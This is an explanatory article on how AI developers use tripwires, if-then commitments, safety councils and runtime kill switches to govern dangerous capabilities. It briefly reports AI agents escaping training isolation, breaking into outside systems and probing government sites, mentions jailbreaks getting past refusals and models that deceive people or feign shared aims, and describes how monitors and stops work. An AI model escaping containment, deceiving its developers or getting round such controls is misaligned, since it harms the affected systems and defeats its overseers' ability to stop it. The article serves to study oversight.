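# Tripwires and standing councils in organisations that deploy AI

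## Background: why organisations plan their response to AI risks in advance

Organisations can use tripwires and standing councils to decide in advance how they will respond to dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). A tripwire is a preset condition that, once met, obliges the organisation to take a stated action, such as adding protections or holding back a release. A standing council is a permanent body that advises on, reviews or decides how the organisation responds to such dangers. Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have written tripwires into published policies.

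Tripwires and standing councils both address a problem of timing. A company learns much of what a large AI model can do only by testing it after training, when the release date may already be set. If the tests show that the model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon, the company needs protections that it may not have. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, allowed for this case in its policy, writing that a model "may reach evaluation thresholds before mitigations at appropriate levels are ready". Holden Karnofsky quotes the passage in a mid-2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

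Karnofsky's primer also explains why the protections are slow to build. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get round the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks. When he wrote, nobody knew how to make refusals reliable without making the model refuse nearly everything. Developers have to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data before training starts, and a second training run to correct an omission is very expensive. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, can undo the refusal training, so the company also needs security strong enough to keep thieves out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing one such set of protections in time. A company that starts this work after a bad test result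 cannot finish it before a launch a few weeks later.

Developers have not had long to prepare. In mid-2024, Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that by February 2026, less than two years later, Anthropic already had in place the protections it had reserved for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. A company can switch on protections out of caution, so this is only an indirect measure of how fast capabilities moved.

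### The case for acting before harm arrives

With many products, an organisation waits for harm and then responds. An essay on "anticipatory ethics" from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives four reasons not to wait with AI: the technology is advancing quickly, research results may be widely used soon after they appear, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence those outcomes beforehand.

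The second feature is the contested one. Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers whom the essay cites, point out that research often takes a long time to turn into working products, which would leave time to wait and see. The essay replies that companies that conduct or fund AI research already supply the software every sector depends on, so a new model can reach billions of people through an ordinary update. It grants that some uses will spread slowly. For an organisation choosing a policy, though, the fastest route to the public matters more than the average speed of adoption, because protections have to be ready before that route opens.

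A more general objection is that people are bad at predicting how technology will affect society. The essay gives several examples, including early forecasts that recommendation algorithms would inevitably shut people into echo chambers. Critics add that talk of powerful future AI lends credence to the industry's marketing and draws attention from harms already occurring. The essay responds by proposing a narrower task, which is to ask only what hazards would follow if plausible extensions of today's systems entered today's institutions. Its main evidence that this works is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities and proposed remedies, and the harm so far has been smaller than their literature gave reason to fear. This suggests that the early work helped, but the fears may instead have been exaggerated, and the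 essay offers no measurement that separates the two explanations.

A conditional plan requires less forecasting, because the organisation can decide what it will do if an AI system gains a certain ability without having to predict when or whether that will happen.

### Foresight, and why it often changes nothing

*Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes foresight as a structured way of using ideas about the future to prepare for change. Practitioners survey experts, scan news and research for early signs of change, and write several scenarios of how events might go. Their aim is to get decision-makers to take a wider range of developments seriously and test current plans against them, not to pick the right scenario.

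An OECD expert group has applied these methods to AI since July 2023. It reviewed the literature, held expert discussions and consulted the public. It identified 21 possible benefits, 38 possible risks and 66 policy options, and selected about ten of each as priorities. The priority options include clearer liability rules, more research on safety and limits on certain "red line" uses. The work is a useful overview of the subject, but none of the priority options specifies an event that would oblige a government to act, or an official responsible for noticing it.

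A working paper by the OECD (2023) defines the "impact gap" as the distance between foresight expertise and its use in pursuit of policy goals. *Futures & Foresight*, a guide from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), attributes the gap partly to institutions, where departments work in silos and senior decision-makers withhold support, and partly to individuals, who dislike uncertainty, fall into groupthink and prefer the status quo. The form of the output can also be an obstacle. ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), a summary of research by Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni, points out that a narrative scenario may not lead to any immediate policy action.

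Nobody seems to have measured the gap well. The School of International Futures (SOIF, 2021), which promotes foresight, acknowledged that the evidence on its impact was limited. So the case that the gap exists rests largely on practitioners' experience and on particular failures.

Many OECD countries rated a pandemic as highly probable before 2020 but did very little to prepare, according to OECD OPSI's *The Triple Challenge of Embedding Strategic Foresight in Government*. In 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an outbreak of lethal influenza. Its final report, quoted in Dan Peters's *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*, found that the country could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. The exercise produced 22 lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) records that work on 14 of them was still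 incomplete in June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Specific bodies were responsible for acting on the lessons. Ministers and officials had set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in 2017, under a Cabinet-level committee, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own bodies. Then the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Scottish board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. The Welsh board appears to have waited for the British one to update the national strategy. By January 2020 the Cabinet-level committee had in effect ceased to exist and the programme was two years behind.

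The inquiry concluded that the work would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer. It also blamed jargon that disguised unfinished tasks, the turnover of officials and the secrecy around the exercises. No one can test its judgement that full implementation would have left the country far better prepared. The record of the boards is firmer evidence, and it counts against the idea that a committee is enough. A body that has a list of tasks but nothing to force a decision can put the tasks off whenever something more urgent turns up.

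### Tying a forecast to an action, and giving it an owner

A tripwire closes the gap by committing the organisation to act if a forecast comes true. The organisation specifies the development it fears and agrees on a response before any launch depends on the decision. The most common form among AI companies is the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with delay if needed. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's worked example, the capability is giving advice good enough for a malicious amateur to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may keep the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Until it can meet both requirements, it should neither release nor store the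 model.

A standing council is responsible for the forecast, because someone has to choose the tripwire's condition, interpret conflicting test results, and declare when the condition is met. OECD OPSI makes a similar point about governments, where foresight needs a mandate and a place in budgeting and legislation before it leads to action. The British boards had some of this and still neglected the work, which is a reason to use a council and a tripwire together. If there is no council, whoever is running the launch interprets ambiguous test results. A council that has no tripwire can keep discussing a risk without acting on it.

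*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain internal triggers and name the bodies that decide. It also finds that the policies treat hazards one at a time. For instance, none of them has an explicit trigger for a cyberattack that disables a research laboratory's biosafety controls.

### The organisations, the models and the tests

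The actions a tripwire can require depend on who adopts it. A developer trains AI models and usually also deploys them, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. A using organisation uses AI built by others, as Microsoft did in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's example of putting OpenAI's models into its Copilot assistant. One company can be both, as Amazon was when it upgraded its Alexa assistant with Anthropic's Claude and its own Nova models. A developer can retrain a model that fails a test, whereas a using organisation mostly has to choose whether, where and under what supervision to run it.

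Developers can also use a model long before they release it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. One example is Google, which used AI systems to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. If they are right, a tripwire that applies only at public release does not cover the period when a developer's strongest model is already writing its software. Outsiders know little about how large that exposure is because, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, companies have published very little about their internal use.

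Developers find out whether a trigger condition holds by running capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. In a cheap evaluation, they ask the model questions about biology and compare its answers with those of people who have no such model to help them. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a second AI system that monitors users' requests and reports harmful ones. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

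### Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Karnofsky had worked on the underlying idea that year with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and he later led the writing of the policy's third version, so his primer describes an idea he helped develop. The policy defined levels of capability and matched each to a set of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels after the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready.

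OpenAI followed late in 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which it marked "Beta". The framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, and allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came in 2024. Its first version defined "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model might pose severe risks, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each level required. All three companies described their documents as early drafts and said the practice would change.

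In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks for managing the risks of their AI models before the next summit, in France in 2025. Under the Seoul commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment primer reproduces, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and to say what it will do when a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all.

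Williams and Freund count eleven companies that had joined Anthropic in adopting a framework by early 2026, for a total of twelve. On that count, at least four of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had none. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had by then built on the frameworks. In version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that a developer that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals.

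## What a tripwire is, and the case for having one

An organisation that promises only to "act if the model becomes dangerous" can argue later about what it meant. A complete tripwire specifies five things in advance: what the organisation watches, what level counts, who checks and how often, what action must follow, and who must take it. The first two make up the trigger condition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several of the five among the features that AI developers' policies share: conditions for halting development, the timing and frequency of tests, and accountability.

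### A worked example: advice on weapons of mass destruction

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) works through one commitment in detail. It addresses the danger that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser and so greatly increase the number of people able to make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

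In Karnofsky's example, the developer watches for a model's ability to coach a malicious amateur interactively. He calls this ability alone the tripwire. In the wider sense of the word, a tripwire includes both the trigger condition, which here is the ability, and the promised response.

Karnofsky sets the tripwire's level mostly in his notes. The malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A "substantial chance" of success could mean, for example, more than 10 per cent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. These details affect how soon a model would reach the tripwire. OpenAI's 2023 framework assumed a person with basic training in a relevant field, who would need a little less help, so a model would reach OpenAI's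 level sooner, other things being equal.

Checking is harder because nobody can run the ideal experiment. Testing whether novices with the model succeed more often than novices without it would mean making and releasing real weapons. Researchers can instead set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of the model to find out where advice helps most. In 2024 most developers relied on cheap question sets, which are far easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that does well may still be a poor adviser if it has memorised similar questions from its training data.

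Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes, specified how often to test, unlike his own example. Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and aimed to set the alarm a factor of six below the level of concern. A model just under the alarm at one test could then grow at most fourfold before the next, which would leave it a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. This margin holds only if dangerous abilities rise fairly smoothly with effective compute.

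When a tripwire is crossed, the developer has to make the model hard to misuse before releasing it and hard to steal before storing it. Karnofsky expects that in practice the developer would have to pause further development at the first warning signs. He suggests having a red team try to defeat the safeguards and certify them only if it fails. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, it might have to keep them private instead. He does not settle whether that would be worth the loss, given how useful open models are.

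The example is least detailed about who must act. Karnofsky writes that a company or a regulator could adopt the commitment and that the developer must carry it out, but he names no office that declares the condition met or orders the pause. He points instead to two companies that share test results or decisions with their boards, and to plans for outside audits. A company that copied the example would have to assign these responsibilities itself.

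### Prohibitions, indicators and computing thresholds

An absolute prohibition has no trigger condition. It would never let a developer release a model with the dangerous ability, whereas Karnofsky's commitment allows release once the safeguards are good enough. Corporate statements can mix the two. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. That statement rules out an outcome without giving a test for it. Their accompanying proposal is closer to a tripwire, because developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing agreed levels of capability. The first level would depend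 on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal is incomplete because OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, points out.

A performance indicator may have a set level, but unlike a tripwire, it requires no action when that level is reached. Extracts in Karnofsky's notes show that Anthropic used both kinds of measure when it tested its Claude 3 models. For some misuse tests it set a low bar, and a model that cleared it would have prompted discussions with experts and a review of transcripts. Anthropic also ran four multiple-choice question sets for information only. The model scored up to about 10 per cent better on these than Claude 2.1, but Anthropic did not have to act on the result.

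A computing-power threshold in a law may serve only to decide whom the law covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. A developer above both thresholds has to publish a safety framework whether or not its model can do anything dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal computing thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's own trigger conditions, does not.

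### Runtime stops

A runtime stop automatically halts a running AI system when monitoring detects a forbidden event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "tripwire" in roughly this sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for a mechanism that tests a system and shuts it down if it finds signs of danger. Writers on company policy later applied the word to promises about what people will do.

OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for making such stops, on 9 November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each research job an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that the job still has permission. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room withdraws the permission and the model produces nothing more for that job. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily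 stores earlier permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request. The job's own program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it can get no further output from the model.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published nine days later, OpenAI says developers should train their most capable models without live internet access. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, they alert security staff and the work halts automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

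The 35 seconds start only after someone or something has detected the problem and decided to stop the job. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, found a gap in the network settings of its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed, so human hesitation may not explain the whole delay. Automatic halts avoid the wait for a decision, but they interrupt harmless work whenever the monitor raises a false alarm. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no figures on Control Room's use or its false alarms, so how often this happens is unknown.

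A runtime stop ends one job, which engineers can restart after a false alarm. A tripwire governs what the organisation does with a model over weeks or months, such as whether to keep training it. An organisation can connect the two by promising that, after a certain kind of stop, it will suspend training until it has found the cause.

### Hard cases

Some commitments resemble tripwires but lack a part, such as a stated action, without which a threshold only gives a warning. For example, Google DeepMind's first framework left safeguards to be chosen case by case. If a model reached the test thresholds before safeguards were ready, the company would put it on hold or "implement additional protocols", and the framework's example of such a protocol was a more precise test. The company could therefore have responded to a model reaching the thresholds partly by testing it again. The UK government's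 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a stricter practice, in which developers commit to specific safeguards at each threshold and prepare to pause if those are missing.

Waivers are harder to classify. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at the "High" level until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Since leaders who want a launch can overrule the group, the rule is an obligation rather than advice only to the extent that the committee can and does hold them to it.

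The same problem arises on a small scale with OpenAI's monitor for a model that works on long tasks. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who presumably wants the work finished and may let it continue after judging the alarm false.

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes replacing such discretion with pass-or-fail gates that halt a release automatically and that no manager can bypass. This protects the decision from pressure, but when a faulty test blocks a harmless model, nobody can correct the mistake. METR took a middle course in wording that Karnofsky quotes. A developer could continue past its limit if rivals were pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models and it had tried everything else. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Such a waiver is compatible with a tripwire because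 the developer decides in advance when it can use the waiver and what it must then disclose.

In other cases the organisation recognises the condition only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to its long-task model after seeing failures that its existing tests had not covered, then built new tests from those failures. The new tests could supply the trigger condition of a tripwire for later models if OpenAI attaches an action to them. In the escape of 20 September, by contrast, the forbidden event was clear beforehand, because the training environment was supposed to prevent outside contact, but the company was slow to act on it.

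### The argument for deciding in advance

The case for choosing conditions and responses early rests on five premises:

1. The organisation can describe the danger before it arrives.
2. Preparing for the danger takes longer than the time between discovering it and the planned launch.
3. Commercial pressure biases the judgement of people who decide at the last moment.
4. The organisation can detect when the condition holds.
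5. The organisation will keep its promise.

Safeguards are slow to build, so an organisation cannot wait until it needs them. Commercial pressure also distorts judgement, which is a reason to set a rule in advance. Without that pressure, a manager would usually decide better with fresh test results than by following a rule written two years before.

Karnofsky himself doubts how well anyone can describe the danger beforehand. He writes that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of, and that harms that build up through many small incidents may be better handled as they appear. The failures of OpenAI's long-task model, for example, were unforeseen. His reply is that one safeguard often works against several dangers. Strong security for a model's weights is useful whatever a thief intends to do with them. This reply is good where the danger is theft or misuse by outsiders, but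 weaker where a model misbehaves inside the company that trained it. An organisation with well-chosen tripwires therefore still needs a way to notice problems it did not foresee.

Early preparation can also be wasted. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and the danger might never come. He answers that the commitment is conditional, so a company whose models stay well below the tripwire pays for little beyond the tests. He thinks this could make the commitment acceptable both to people who expect dangerous models soon and to people who think they will never arrive. The argument is weaker for a company near the tripwire, which has to build the safeguards before it knows whether it needs them.

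Events in 2026 suggest that late preparation is expensive too. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused some of its research. It reported that raising security standards for training and testing had taken substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delay. It announced Control Room four months after the break-in, by which time the September escape had also happened.

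Amin and colleagues argue from a review of 130 studies that developers in a commercial race concentrate on what they can measure, such as speed and benchmark scores, and discount diffuse harms. This is plausible, but their preprint is weak support for it because they attribute the Hugging Face incident to exposed access tokens and leaked secrets, which does not match OpenAI's account of agents breaking out of isolation.

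There is also evidence that managers can choose caution under pressure. Anews reports that OpenAI paused training in September and later cited the competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents. Two decisions are too few to show that managers will do this reliably, and OpenAI's came after its agents had already caused trouble.

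The same pressure can affect the people who write a tripwire, and they may set the level so high that they never expect a model to reach it. They also know less than the people who will later have the test results. The argument for still deciding early is that strict terms are easier to accept when no particular product is waiting to be released, and an organisation can amend them as it learns. That argument is strongest when outsiders can see the terms and object to a level set too high.

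The premise that developers can detect dangerous abilities may be the least secure. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely, because different prompts, further training or better tools may bring out something the tests missed. A safety margin like Anthropic's factor of six allows for some of this error. Developers also have to test early enough to cover the internal use that Stix and colleagues expect to come first. Karnofsky concedes that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who believe the risks are both huge and imminent.

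Another reply is to change what the developer has to prove. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. An inconclusive test would then hold up the run, whereas an ordinary tripwire might let it go ahead. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

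The main evidence for whether organisations keep their promises is their track record, though Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### Conditions that have already been met

Some critics argue that developers should also honour the commitments a cautious person would have written in 2020, which might have included a pause if AI systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. The critics want companies to stop at least until safety researchers agree on remedies and the companies have fully applied them. They would include borderline cases, because they think companies should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

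One answer is that nobody made these promises, and that it is easy in hindsight to pick the conditions that came true. The reconstructed conditions also don't specify how serious the deception must be. A single deceptive answer in a laboratory test and months of deception in real work would both meet them, although the two cases might call for very different responses. Researchers may also have learned that some early signs were less alarming than they once seemed.

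That last point could excuse almost anything. A company that has just reached its own written threshold can claim to have learned that the threshold was too strict, and it may have a motive to say so if a launch is waiting. The claim is more credible if the company revised the threshold before it saw the result and published its reasons. The retroactive objection is therefore a warning about written tripwires as well as unwritten ones, since people can get used to a danger that arrives gradually.

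OpenAI's September halt was its second in three months, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, so the complaint that nobody pauses is out of date. Both halts followed incidents. The critics had wanted safety researchers to agree on what was enough, but OpenAI kept the decision about when to resume for itself, saying that it would restart once it was confident of additional safeguards. The pause in training its most capable models ended on 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞, and the company added two independent layers of network blocking.

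## How trigger conditions are chosen

To set a tripwire, an organisation has to decide which of many possible dangers to cover, what to watch for, and what level should trigger the tripwire. The organisation starts with descriptions of possible futures and should end with a level that a test can measure.

### From scenarios to signposts

Planners in water management and transport have a method for choosing trigger conditions. Warren Walker, a professor at Delft University of Technology, first outlined it with colleagues in 2001, and Walker (2015), in *Adapt or Perish*, describes a later form called dynamic adaptive planning. He intends it for "deep uncertainty", where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible outcomes are, or how to value them. AI risk fits the definition on all three counts. Walker argues that under deep uncertainty, a plan made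 for the most likely future can fail if events depart from it slightly, and a handful of well-made scenarios will miss most of what could happen.

Planners who use the method first define success and assemble a basic plan. They then list the conditions the plan depends on and ask how each could fail. They strengthen the plan at once against the failures they think likely, and set up signposts and triggers for the uncertain ones. Signposts are the variables to monitor, and triggers are the levels at which someone must act. Planners also prepare the responses beforehand, including any engineering studies and finance. A response may protect the plan, correct it or, if its basic assumptions no longer hold, reopen the whole plan. The approach is central to Dutch climate adaptation in water management, and planners drew on it for the Thames estuary.

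In a hypothetical AI case, a developer plans to offer a model to the public and rely on its refusals to keep dangerous biological advice from users. The plan fails if users can easily get round the refusals. The signpost could be how long hired testers take to find a jailbreak, and the trigger could be any time under 40 hours. The prepared response could be for engineers to switch on a second, pre-built filter the same day. The developer chooses the signpost by asking how its own plan could fail, so it does not need to forecast who will attack the model or when.

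Robust decision making is a more systematic way to find the breaking points. As *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes it, analysts test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures instead of one forecast. They might vary how fast capabilities grow, how long safeguards take and how many people would misuse the model, then look for the combinations in which the strategy fails. If a release policy fails mainly when capabilities grow quickly, the growth rate should be a signpost. People who disagree about how likely fast growth is can still agree that the policy would fail if it happened. The method's weakness is its reliance on a model of how capabilities turn into harm, because any mistakes in that model will affect every future the analysts test.

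*Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) proposes a four-step process for AI practitioners: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. It criticises computer scientists for treating anticipation as prediction and often stopping once they have named a few harms. In the planning step, a team decides whom to involve, what counts as the system, which outcomes to consider, which methods to use and how it will respond.

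Katzman and colleagues give the example of an imaginary chatbot for American veterans who are waiting to see a mental health counsellor. A team that studied only the software would look for bad advice, but one that also studied the counselling service might see that veterans could come to depend on the chatbot, or that the government could cite heavy use as a reason to cut in-person appointments. A useful signpost is therefore whether the chatbot supplements other care or disrupts it. Katzman and colleagues set no threshold for this signpost, so the government would still have to decide how large a fall in appointments obliges it to act.

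In the evaluation step, Katzman and colleagues advise against judging the process by how accurate its forecasts were, because a harm that a team foresees and prevents never appears. Tripwires have the same problem. If no model ever meets a trigger condition, the danger may not have been real, the developer may have avoided it, or the trigger level may have been too high to be useful. An organisation therefore has to review how it chose the condition as well as whether any model has met it.

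Few organisations seem to do the early steps thoroughly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Methods for doing so are immature, partly because what a leading model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software around it.

### Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire capability

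Scenario work can produce more signposts than anyone can afford to monitor. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, offers five criteria for choosing the capabilities that deserve costly preparation. When he published them in December 2024, AI companies had issued thresholds of their own with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. His criteria are:

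1. There is a plausible account of how a widely deployed model with the capability would endanger society.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of the hardest useful tests.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The second criterion excludes dangers that a developer can remove quickly and cheaply, because the developer can do so as soon as the danger looks possible. For the third, Karnofsky looked for a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He based these figures on the principle that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying the model's benefits. He counts only the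 damage that would remain after society had reacted. AI-assisted fraud may fail this test because banks would probably improve their detection after the first incidents.

OpenAI sets its bar higher in one respect, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, gives only partial credit for this definition, because OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to it or state what probability of such harm it would accept. Karnofsky's adjectives also leave the probability unclear, since "nontrivial" could mean one in a thousand or one in twenty.

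He proposes six capabilities, each with a limit evaluation, which is the hardest relevant test a developer could in principle run and use for important decisions.

| Capability | Possible damage, in Karnofsky's view | Limit evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars, by comparison with Covid-19 | Amateurs with the model's help attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
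| Raising moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top team in 2023 | Possibly well above that of a natural pandemic | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need leading experts |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Specialists of middling ability attempt difficult attacks on partners who have agreed to take part |
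| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Tens of billions of dollars a year, if defenders cannot keep up | Researchers who hunt for such flaws see whether the model greatly raises their success rate |
| Dramatically lowering the cost of professional persuasion | Hard to quantify | Persuasion experts try to beat the best known cost per changed vote in a randomised trial |
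| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Speculative, with extinction among the outcomes that some people fear | The model attempts real research work, and the developer watches for faster progress |

Karnofsky's list of capabilities depends less on damage figures than it appears to. He puts the damage from the two weapons capabilities above $100 billion by comparing them with a real pandemic. For software flaws, he starts from the NotPetya attack of 2017, which cost an estimated $10 billion, and supposes that such attacks become far more common. He concedes that the case for both cyber capabilities is probably weaker than for some of the others. Persuasion and AI research have no damage estimate and are on the list because the harm could plausibly be as large. He based the list on conversations with company teams, government institutes and outside experts, along with rough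 damage estimates, and he expected further analysis to remove some entries and add others.

The fifth criterion also shapes the list. To avoid pure speculation, Karnofsky mostly considers abilities that some human expert already has and could use while working remotely. He also leaves out a capability if another one would give early warning of it. Automated AI research, for instance, stands in for automated research in robotics or surveillance, because developers are likely to optimise their models for their own work first. This keeps the number of tests manageable, but it gives no warning if a specialised model becomes dangerous in one of those fields without being good at AI research.

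### Limit evaluations and the cheaper tests below them

Limit evaluations address the vague wording of early company thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which two teams could test in very different ways. A threshold's meaning is much less open to dispute if the developer specifies a particular set of laboratory tasks that amateurs must complete with the model's help.

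The developer can then derive cheaper tests by looking for something a model must be able to do before it could pass the limit evaluation, such as answering questions about laboratory procedure. A failure is reassuring, but a model that passes needs a harder test, as with the question sets that most developers used in 2024. As models improve, they pass the cheaper tests one after another, and the developer has to use tests closer to the limit evaluation.

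A model that passes the limit evaluation might still be harmless in practice, because a controlled trial differs from the outside world. But by then, no practical test remains that could show that it is harmless. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, and adopt the costly safeguards.

One precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to find out how easily such weapons might spread. A comparable trial with an AI model would be slow and expensive. Participants would also have to use the model as well as a determined adversary would, since a half-hearted attempt would make it look safer than it is. Karnofsky includes only tests that someone could run within about a year, but that is a long time to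 hold a commercial release, so in practice a developer would have to start designing the trial while its models were still failing the cheaper tests.

### What each kind of trigger catches, and how late

Karnofsky's six triggers all concern capability, as do the if-then commitments that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key part of developers' safety frameworks. Capability triggers are attractive because a developer can test a model's abilities before anyone outside has used it.

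The warning can still come late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this delay mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assume that AI systems become more dangerous by one point per period. The result of each round of testing is the highest level of danger that any test detects. With sensitive tests all along the scale, the developer is on average half a period late in discovering that the threshold has been crossed. With tests a quarter as sensitive, the average delay is one and a half periods, and the developer has just under a 10 per cent chance of never noticing.

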